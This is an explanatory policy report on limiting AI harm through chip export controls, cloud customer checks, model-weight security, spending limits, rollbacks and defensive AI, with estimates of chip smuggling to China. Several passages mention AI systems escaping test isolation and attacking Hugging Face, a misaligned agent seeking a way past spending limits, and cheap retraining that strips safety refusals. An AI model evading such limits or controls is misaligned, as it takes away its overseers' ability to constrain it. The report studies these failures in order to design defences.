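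### The hostile buyer

Chip controls work best against hostile buyers, because they need many chips and keep them for a long time. How well each mechanism works depends on whether the buyer minds being caught. A trading company in Malaysia that hopes to keep buying from Nvidia has much to lose if a location check gives a suspicious result, but a government that already has its chips and expects no more has little to lose and would ignore the check. Licences could still deny that government most of the chips' value, provided its engineers could not bypass them.

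A state has the money, laboratories and time to tamper with the chips it holds, so O'Gara and colleagues want several layers of protection and strong evidence that bypassing them is costly. Ansari argues for a less demanding standard, similar to nuclear inspection, which allows for the possibility of tampering as long as inspectors would notice it. This standard seems right for an agreement between governments that let inspectors in, but it is not enough against a buyer that refuses all inspections.

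A hostile buyer of AI chips remains a danger if alignment is solved only for the leading models. If it is solved for every model, the buyer would first have to train a system with worse aims or modify an existing one. Measuring the computation used for training could reveal a new training run on the scale of the leading models. It would probably not reveal the removal of good aims from an existing model, because that takes far less computation.

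### The harmful request

An AI system needs very little computing power to answer a user who asks for help with a crime. Suppose a model performs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. A reply of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or a fifth of a second on one of the 10,000 chips. The training run in the earlier example took about 150 billion times as much computation.

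Besides size, another difficulty is that the harm can depend on who sends a letter and why, which no measurement of the chip can show. A swindler who wants a touching letter from a grandson short of money can send the same request as a real grandson and receive the same letter. The chip then performs the same multiplications for both.

More elaborate checks can recognise broad types of work. Ansari cites software that used signs such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested whether it still works when a user tries to disguise the training. Recognising training is also much easier than judging whether a particular use is harmful. Even an attempt to seize a state with millions of AI copies might produce chip activity similar to that of a popular chatbot under heavy use.

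Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running locally could review a developer's activity without revealing it to outsiders. This might help, but the reviewer would be another AI system, which could be wrong or lack context just as the system under review could.

Chips could reduce this kind of misuse in a less direct way. Petrie and colleagues say flexHEG could enforce a rule that a model's weights be encrypted so that they run only on approved chips. Someone who stole the file could not simply load it onto other hardware and remove its safeguards. If alignment is solved at the frontier and the leading models refuse to help criminals, this rule would protect those refusals. It would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can already run elsewhere. In *Part III* of the same study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also expect that malicious people could still get small amounts of computing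 power outside the system, and the swindler needs only a small amount.

### The accident

Rules enforced through chips are least suited to preventing accidents, whichever sense of "solved" applies to alignment. The system that ordered too much heating oil ran on a chip that was in the right country, had every reason to hold a valid licence and was performing a permitted kind of computation. Ordering 4,000 litres takes no more computing power than ordering 2,000, so a limit on computing power could not have distinguished the mistaken order from a correct one.

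The mechanisms are also slow compared with many accidents. Knight Capital lost its money in about 45 minutes, and a licence that expires at the end of the month would not have prevented the loss. An issuer could send chips a command to stop immediately, but somebody would first have to notice the problem and decide to send it. OpenAI could have stopped its own test at any time before the attack on Hugging Face, but its staff saw no need to, so a switch in the chips would not have helped.

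A cap on the number of connected chips could limit how many copies of a system run together, and therefore the size of some accidents. But the 200,000 savings assistants in the bank run could be spread across many owners and data centres, each well below the cap.

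## How can data centres, cloud services and networks limit harm?

Cloud companies, banks and suppliers can often recognise a mistaken order that a chip would process like any other, and they can refuse to go ahead. The cloud company knows who is renting the chip, the bank knows how much money is leaving an account, and the supplier knows what the customer usually buys. They limit harm from misuse mainly by controlling who gets a great deal of computing power or a copy of the model, and harm from malfunction mainly by restricting how much a system can do before a person looks at it.

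### Checking who rents the chips

A cloud company can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a chip that has gone abroad is hard for a government to recover. Partly for this reason, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want the US government to make cloud companies check their largest customers, as banks already must.

The checks would begin as a customer's total computation approached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggest an initial threshold of about the amount used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. The customer would have to prove that it is a registered company, name its directors, identify anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it, and say broadly what it wants the computing power for. The cloud company would compare the answers with government registers, keep records, and report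 customers that match a high-risk profile, for instance because the source of their money is unclear.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and proposes that providers refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they have not verified. Under a related US rule of November 2026, chip suppliers must already ask whether the customers of foreign data centres have ties to China or certain other countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

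A threshold this high leaves out the swindler and almost every other criminal. Egan and Heim accept this, and note that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Their scheme targets people who want to train a powerful new model, and governments would have to extend it to cover someone who wanted to run millions of copies of an existing one. An identity check might stop a front company with no traceable owner, but it reveals little about intentions, so a defence ministry planning a coup would pass.

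Similar checks in banking have a mixed record. Egan and Heim recount that from 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the duty to report large transactions, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, but some customers then began splitting payments to stay below the reporting threshold. In 2022 financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion on complying with financial crime rules. This evidence shows that banks respond to penalties, but not how much crime the checks prevented. Checks on cloud customers should cost far less, because so few of them would reach the threshold for checks.

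### What a cloud company can tell without reading customers' data

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and few would accept a rule that made them read customers' code. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that, without reading the code, providers can learn roughly how much computation a customer has used and whether the customer is training a model or running one.

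A cloud provider can use a customer's invoice to calculate a rough upper limit on the customer's computation. If a customer rents 500 chips for 30 days and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is at most about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about an eighth of the European threshold, so the customer cannot have trained a model above the threshold on those chips that month. The provider can rule out most of its customers this way.

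A cloud provider can also look at power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expect a very large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of data passing between them and little traffic to or from the internet. A chatbot's chips, by contrast, exchange messages with its users all day. In six interviews, cloud companies said they often already collect such data to keep their machines running well.

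Heim and colleagues doubt that the 95 per cent accuracy researchers have reached in recognising AI workloads would carry over to a commercial data centre. The researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few types of hardware. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 large customers were training a model without declaring it, software that was wrong 5 per cent of the time would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 50 of the other 990. Most flags would be false, so a flag would justify contacting the customer but not reporting them to the police. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers first declare what they are doing, and that the provider follow up where the measurements are unclear.

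The provider still cannot see which model a customer is running or what it is writing. "Confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, might one day let customers prove particular facts, such as that they ran a safety test, without revealing anything else. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the available methods in a similar order, though they call their ratings preliminary. They see no technological obstacle to monitoring and limits at the data-centre level, but say that software for monitoring AI tasks lacks even working prototypes.

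A provider that finds a violation can stop a job, reduce the number of chips or suspend the account. Cloud companies routinely suspend accounts. Heim and colleagues say that providers cannot yet block a particular model, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data to recognise it.

Suspension is a weak remedy when the customer and the provider are the same company. Some leading developers run their own data centres, and others have exclusive partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's own use as well. But self-reporting is a poor check on misuse by developers, which is one of the main dangers left if alignment is solved at the frontier.

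### Protecting model weights from theft

Even if the leading models are aligned with developers who forbid serious harm, a thief who copies the weights can train the refusals away, and no cloud company can suspend a copy that runs on the thief's own machines. Protecting the weights therefore preserves some of the safety gained through alignment.

The US research institute RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal or misuse model weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. It also defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a developer's machine-learning software, while the best-resourced state might have more than an 80 per cent chance.

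The recommended measures are mostly ordinary good security practice. Developers should keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, watch for disloyal employees, and pay outsiders to attempt a break-in. RAND found in 2024 that none of its priority measures was widely used, although developers could introduce all of them within a year.

Two years later, progress was modest. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites two people familiar with the matter who put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The claim comes from the Financial Times, and Reuters could not confirm it, but it fits Anthropic's own account. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against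 sophisticated insiders and government hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

Security Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for reaching it and estimates that a developer would need six to twelve months. Level 5 is much more burdensome. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes buildings that run finished models behind devices that let data pass in only one direction. These could be built now with proven technology, but they have limited connections and fixed software, and few people may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and trials. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could hardly work this way, and tighter security would also slow the development of new models.

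Securing model weights does nothing to limit harm from open-weight models. For closed models, current defences may keep out a criminal gang but probably not a determined state, and states are also the thieves most likely to have enough chips to make full use of stolen weights.

### A thousand times too much yeast

None of these measures prevents an honest mistake. A chain of 40 bakeries might use an aligned AI agent that tries to buy each shop the ingredients it needs. One shop needs 20 kg of dried yeast, at $5 a kilogram, and enters 20,000 in a form that asks for grams. The agent reads the number as kilograms and prepares an order for 20 tonnes, which would cost $100,000 instead of $100.

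The agent has no doubts, so it doesn't stop to ask. The table shows what each of several outside limits would do on its own. It assumes that the chain places 20,000 orders a year, 400 of them above $1,000, and that checking an order takes three minutes. The numbers are invented.

| Limit | Effect on the mistake | Cost of the limit | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved products and suppliers only | None, because yeast is an approved product | Somebody must keep the list up to date | $99,900 of unwanted yeast |
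| A manager must sign for any order above $1,000 | Stops it, if the manager reads the order | About 20 hours of checking a year | The yeast arrives a few hours late |
| At most $2,000 per shop per day | Stops it | Delays large orders that are correct | The yeast arrives a few hours late |
| Try the agent in one shop first | Keeps a faulty form from misleading it in all 40 | The other 39 shops wait | About $100,000 instead of $4 million |

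The list of approved suppliers would stop other mistakes, such as an order to a fraudulent website, even if it seems useless here. If the chain also restricts the agent's network access to those suppliers' sites, the agent cannot look elsewhere online for more yeast when the suppliers run out.

The signature is the cheapest limit that stops the order, but it fails if the supplier's website accepts no more than 100 kg at a time. The agent will then place 200 orders of $500 each, all below the $1,000 limit. It splits the order because the website requires it, not to avoid the manager. The daily limit now lets four orders through, so the shop gets 400 kg of yeast and loses $1,900. Limiting the agent to ten orders an hour also helps, because the full 20 tonnes would take 20 hours to order. That gives somebody time to notice, though each hour before they do costs another $5,000.

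Trying the agent in one shop reveals only faults that are there from the start. If the form switches from kilograms to grams a year later, all 40 shops will already be using the agent.

AI developers already release some models in stages. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes how Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to about 50 vetted partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. The staged release gave defenders time to repair flaws before a model that capable was generally available, but nobody knows how many attacks it prevented.

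### Undoing the order and finding its owner

If the limits fail, the chain can try to cancel the order. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rollbacks* for the systems that allow this, and compares them with a bank's power to void a fraudulent payment. Cancelling may cost almost nothing before the lorry leaves. After that, somebody has to pay for the transport, and another bakery may already have gone without yeast because the supplier had promised it all to the chain. Some harms can't be undone, such as an injury caused by a robot.

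Easy cancellation also makes people less careful. If the supplier bears the cost of every reversed order, the chain has less reason to pay a manager to check its orders. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollbacks like insurance, so that users pay a premium or part of each loss. Suppliers may still resist, because they cannot plan around orders that might be reversed.

The supplier could also have phoned before loading the lorry, if it had known whom to call. Chan and colleagues propose *agent IDs*, which would identify each running copy of an agent and could link it to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only to someone with a good reason to ask.

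IDs for AI agents would also help against misuse. If a swindler's agent splits a fraud among several other agents, IDs could link them all to the swindler's agent. But this works only if most services ask for IDs, whereas a spending limit protects a business even if no others adopt one. By reducing anonymity, IDs can also endanger whistleblowers.

An agent's ID could also carry certificates, such as one confirming that a person regularly reviews the agent's actions. But a badly run certification scheme may be worse than none. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One analysis found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

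Several of these measures would have helped the bank when its customers' 200,000 savings assistants all withdrew money at once. Chan and colleagues suggest separate *agent channels*, through which a service deals only with AI agents. The bank could have closed that channel for an hour and kept serving people at the counter. This would not have helped if most assistants had logged in through the ordinary website.

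Sometimes the owner has to stop the agent itself. A shutdown procedure should specify in advance who may do this, how quickly, and what happens to unfinished work. Switching off the bakery's agent does not cancel an order it has already sent. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses when they removed the wrong software in a hurry.

### Limits that bind honest and dishonest traders alike

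Financial markets already use limits of this kind. Since 2011, US brokers with direct access to an exchange have had to use systems that reject an order before it is sent if it would take the customer past a preset credit limit or appears to be an error. Because the software only compares numbers, it blocks such an order whether the trader is dishonest, has mistyped or is running a faulty program.

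Exchanges can also stop trading for everyone. On 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed within minutes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The price stopped falling and soon began to recover. China fared much worse in January 2016 with a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the regulator suspended it. A common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling.

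These two episodes suggest that a known threshold can hasten the panic it is meant to stop. If the bank had announced that it would close the agent channel once it had lost a tenth of its deposits, each savings assistant would have had another reason to withdraw first. The episodes can't establish how well halts work, because nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts.

The bakery's spending limit, like a broker's, applies regardless of why the agent places an order. It blocks an order for $100,000 whether the agent has misread a unit, has been taken over by a thief, or is pursuing some goal of its own. A company can therefore use the limit without knowing whether alignment is solved. But the limit is more dependable if the agent is aligned, because a capable misaligned agent might look for a way past it, while an aligned one would report the problem and wait.

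A limit can restrain misuse only if it is held by someone other than the person misusing the system, such as a bank, an exchange or a cloud company. The chain's owner can raise the $1,000 threshold whenever he likes, and he would if he were the fraudster. Even a limit held by someone else restrains only what it measures, so a swindler could stay below a $1,000 limit by taking $900 from each pensioner.

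Limits also fail when people set them up badly. Knight's account limit failed this way, even though the rule on checking orders was already in force, and the isolation of Anthropic's test machines failed this way too. The bakery's limit could fail because of the same kind of mistake as the order. If an employee enters $1,000 as 100,000 cents and the software reads the figure as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000, and an order for exactly that amount goes through. The chain could catch this early by sending an absurdly large order to a test account every month and checking that the limit blocks it.

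## How well do these controls work, and what escapes them?

Controls on AI chips are hard to check because people who get past them seldom report it. The closest thing to a real test is the US restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022 and which the Commerce Department has rewritten several times since.

### How many chips reached China

CNAS (2023), an American think tank, guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China in 2023. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024. This number is the median of a model that extrapolates from known cases, and later estimates build on it. Grunewald and Fist think the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

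Grunewald and Fist relied partly on reports from six news outlets, which had independently found large-scale smuggling. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for listings of whole servers and 400 for single cards. In total, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

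Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI admits is very uncertain. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell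 in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and got 700,000.

Epoch AI's figure of 169,000 chips for 2024 alone is close to Grunewald and Fist's, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI modelled the Chinese side on their method. Customs records are more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, but smuggling would explain the gap well, because selling these chips is legal inside China and an importer there has little reason to hide them.

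### What prosecutors have found

In the largest case, US prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through a front company. They explicitly allege that servers worth $510 million reached China. Most of the allegations on Epoch AI's list were still unproven in April 2026, but a smaller case, against Hao Global, had led to a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. In Singapore, authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

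Some chips are unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

The smugglers' methods are simple. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia buys the chips legally, relabels them as tea or toys, ships them on and disappears. Grunewald and Fist report that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, had six export control officers for East, South and South-East Asia. The profits from three reported smuggling cases were probably more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget.

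Prices give some idea of how much the controls hurt Chinese buyers. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. A rich company can afford either price, so for buyers who can find a dealer, the controls have worked more like a tax than a ban.

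The controls may still have limited China's total computing power. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, China has only about 9 per cent of the world total. Nobody knows what its share would have been without the controls. Despite the shortage, Chinese developers have released open-weight models that trail the leading models by months.

### Substitutes and changes of policy

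A control can also fail because the buyer finds another supplier. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a politician who voted for strict limits on satellite exports in 1998 recalls that foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He expects chip controls to have the same effect, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

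The precedent is a fair warning, but American controls were not the only reason for Huawei's growth. China itself restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 after the United States allowed sales again in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports a letter in which John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, states that Huawei also used a front company to obtain millions of chip dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024. Checking the location of Nvidia's chips would not have revealed this.

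American policy has also changed direction. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some sales to China possible, case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips as fast as Nvidia's H200. By Epoch AI's median estimate, that would be more computing power than smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Because the rules have changed so often, it is hard to say how well a steady and properly funded control would have worked.

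### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. Renting appeared to be legal, so it was easier than smuggling. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes chips rented abroad, so Chinese companies have access to more computing power than the figures for chips inside China suggest.

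The Commerce Department tried to close this route with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. "Interim final" means that the rule already applies while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027. Its main terms are:

- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, certain countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them.
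- A "large amount" is more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. This is equivalent to about 750 H100s.
- The owner of chips already abroad also needs a licence if it starts renting out that much to such a company. Data centres that were doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days to get one.
- Suppliers must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes that they knew about any forbidden use.
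- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever will use them, except when they go to American companies that file reports.
- Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt from the limit on rented computing power.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, and that linked data centres count as one. A customer therefore cannot escape the controls by renting 700 chips at each of ten connected sites, but might still do so if the sites are unconnected. These chips would be poor for training a large model, which needs fast connections between them, but good for running many copies of a finished one.

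The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently believing it needed one. The rule is too recent for anyone to know how much renting it will prevent.

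### The Chip Security Act

Congress is also considering a bill aimed at the smuggling itself, the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require a way to tell whether an exported AI chip has gone somewhere forbidden. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had put the Act into its version of the annual defence bill by November 2026. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the final version. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances look good.

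The Act may require less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the 2025 version. The department could choose either timed signals or just "periodic" audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by ordering surprise visits.

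If the Act works, it will make it much harder to re-export new chips from Malaysia to China. It will not recover the chips already there or limit Huawei's own production.

### A rival state is an unusual target

These measures mainly target a rival state and its companies. BIS justifies the November rule by citing weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. None of these requires a misaligned system, and a Chinese military AI that did exactly what its commanders wanted would worry American officials more than an unreliable one. The export controls are therefore a case of governments restricting hardware because of what people might do with obedient AI.

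However, the record is only indirect evidence about misuse in general. China has money, engineers, its own chip industry and a government that does not punish the dealers. A terrorist group has none of these, so controls that work badly against China might still stop the group from acquiring 50,000 chips. But a terrorist group or a gang of swindlers does not need 50,000 chips. The record may therefore understate how well chip controls work against private groups that want large numbers of chips, and it shows almost nothing about people who need only a few.

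### Misuse that needs little computing power

The easiest way to misuse AI is to run a model that somebody else has trained. With the figures used earlier, a model needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. A server with eight chips, each working at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could produce

8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 16,000 tokens a second,

or about 1.4 million letters of 1,000 tokens a day. Even at a tenth of that speed, the swindler could write to every pensioner in a large city within days. The November threshold is almost a hundred times the size of this server.

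Adapting a model takes little more. Training needs about three times as much computation per token as running the model does, so training it further on 10 million tokens takes

10,000,000 × 6 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The same server could do this in about half an hour. These numbers are illustrative, but they agree with the 2023 finding that a few hundred dollars could remove most of a model's safety features. The person needs the model's weights, and American rules have moved away from controlling those. Holland & Knight note that the November rule formally removes an export control on model weights that the government had never enforced.

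A small specialised model can also be dangerous. Urbina and colleagues, who worked on AI for drug discovery, reported in 2022 that, as a test, they had used one of their models to look for poisons. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made any of them, and anyone who wanted to would still need the ingredients, a laboratory and the skill to use it, which is where the novices in the biology trial had trouble. Limits on chips do not affect any of those steps, though controls on chemicals and laboratory supplies might.

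### What efficiency gains do to a threshold

Some misuse does need a new and very capable model, and here the amount of computing power matters. But that amount shrinks as developers find better training methods. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the requirement falls to a third every year, then after four years it is

10²⁶ / 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

If it falls to a sixth every year, it is

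10²⁶ / 6⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP.

The table shows how long a company would need to train such a model on 750 rented H100s, the most the November rule allows without a licence. At 40 per cent of full speed, these chips together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after four years | Training time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |
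| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 48 days |
| Sixfold | 8 × 10²² | 3 days |

The threshold is therefore strict today but could be nearly useless in four years. It counts processing performance, so a faster chip uses up more of the allowance, but it doesn't adjust for better methods. BIS could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to check many more customers, most of them harmless.

The rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of roughly five to fourteen months. That corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so threefold is near the middle and sixfold just above the top. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and the computation needed for a particular dangerous ability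 might fall faster or more slowly. Outsiders may also progress more slowly than average if the leading companies keep their best methods secret, or faster by training on those companies' model outputs.

### What the delay is worth

Efficiency gains also help the developers who already have the most chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an *access effect*, which lets more people train a model of a given ability, from a *performance effect*, which lets everyone train a better model with the chips they have. The largest users of computing power therefore tend to reach a new ability first. They can find out how dangerous it is, and governments can prepare, before smaller developers reach it.

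For example, suppose the leader has 100 times as much computing power as a smaller developer whose stock of chips never grows. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the smaller developer can train the leader's present model after about 4.2 years. If it becomes six times as efficient each year, the delay is about 2.6 years. Without controls that keep the smaller developer's stock from growing, the delay would be shorter.

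Chip controls can delay others who have to reproduce a model's abilities by training. They work much less well once somebody publishes or steals the weights, because an outsider then needs only enough chips to run the model. Delaying training by years achieves little if anyone can download an open-weight model with the same abilities after six months, so the value of chip controls depends heavily on what developers do with their weights.

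Being first also doesn't remove dangers that depend on a model's absolute ability. If a model is good enough to help someone make a pathogen, it remains so when the leaders have one ten times better. The better systems help only if the leaders can use them to develop vaccines, repair software or create other protections in time.

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Rob Wiblin from when GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, Heim calls stopping access forever a very high burden and claims only that controls delay it by some years. One of his reasons was that computing power had been growing fourfold a year, while efficiency gains, which reduce the computing power needed, had grown more slowly. That would hold if efficiency improved threefold a year, but not if it improved sixfold.

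After that, Heim expects defence to matter more. Wiblin describes AI systems that constantly watch the internet and step in, faster than people can follow, when someone begins to do serious harm. Heim thinks such systems might be enough, especially if governments also monitor data centres, because most people do not want to do terrible things and the defenders should have better models. He says that he is speculating and that the work might be more manual. The interview's introduction describes the prospect as more terrifying than reassuring.

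### What is within reach

Chip controls have the best chance against harm that takes an enormous number of copies. Suppose a plotter needs three million copies of a model to do the work of a civil service, each writing 50 tokens a second. They would need

3,000,000 × 50 × 2 × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second,

or 75,000 chips at 40 per cent of full speed. That is a hundred times the November threshold, and hard to hide from a government that is looking. If alignment is solved at the frontier, this may be the most useful thing the controls can do, provided that the plotter is not the government running them. But efficiency gains apply here too. If running a model became three times cheaper every year, about 930 chips would be enough after four years.

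The controls can only delay an outsider who wants to train a model with today's most dangerous abilities. If alignment is solved only in principle, they also delay a careless developer who would train such a model without the safe method. The delay might last several years or barely one, depending on how fast efficiency improves and whether anyone publishes a comparable model first.

Fraud, adapted open-weight models and small specialised models almost completely escape these controls, whether alignment is solved in principle or at the frontier. Most accidents also escape them, whichever sense of "solved" is used.

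If alignment is solved everywhere, chip controls could still catch or delay a large training run meant to produce a system with worse aims. They would miss someone who retrained an existing model to give it such aims, which might take half an hour on one server if today's methods still worked. Keeping alignment solved everywhere would therefore require protecting model weights or making good aims much harder to remove.

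## Could defensive AI, law and stronger institutions replace the controls?

Someone can accept that AI will remain dangerous and still think chip controls are unnecessary. They can argue that once alignment is solved at the frontier, defenders will have the best systems and can rely on them. Software repairs, vaccines, police work and law could then deal with whoever still wants to do harm. Chip controls only delay most attackers, so other defences have to be ready when the delay ends. If aligned AI can prepare those defences quickly, the delay may be of little use.

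### What aligned systems could do for defenders

Suppose a regional hospital runs programs from forty suppliers and has three people to look after them. An aligned AI system could check the programs for flaws every night, write fixes and watch the network for intruders. It would start with an advantage over attackers because it could inspect machines that they see only from outside. But the hospital would have to give it access to almost everything, which would be reckless if the system might pursue aims of its own. Attackers want reliable systems too, but they have less to lose if one misbehaves. Solving alignment may therefore help defenders more than attackers.

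*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) gives a more general reason for optimism. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues that the damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. With its estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a pariah state that ranks 178th in income per person. Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence, and he expects the present order to survive as long as the computing power devoted to safety dominates what attackers have.

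Barak uses "alignment" to mean that a system reasonably follows a written specification, and he accepts that somebody could write one that demands maximum harm. His argument therefore requires people who want to keep order to have far more of the aligned AI than people who don't, but it doesn't require alignment to be solved everywhere.

How much more computing power defenders need than attackers depends on how much easier attack is than defence. If defenders devote 20 units of computing power to safety for every unit that attackers have, but stopping an attack takes 50 times as much as making one, the defenders lose. They could devote two and a half times as much to safety, find a defence that needs less computing power, or use chip controls to help cut the attackers' computing power by 60 per cent. None of this would be necessary if the defenders' advantage were already a thousand to one,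 which is roughly what someone optimistic about defensive AI has to believe.

Barak also wants AI companies to rely less on refusals and more on detection, since a person who is serious about building a weapon won't give up because a chatbot declined to help. If a plot takes 200 requests, and monitoring has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance that the plotter escapes notice is

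0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8 per cent.

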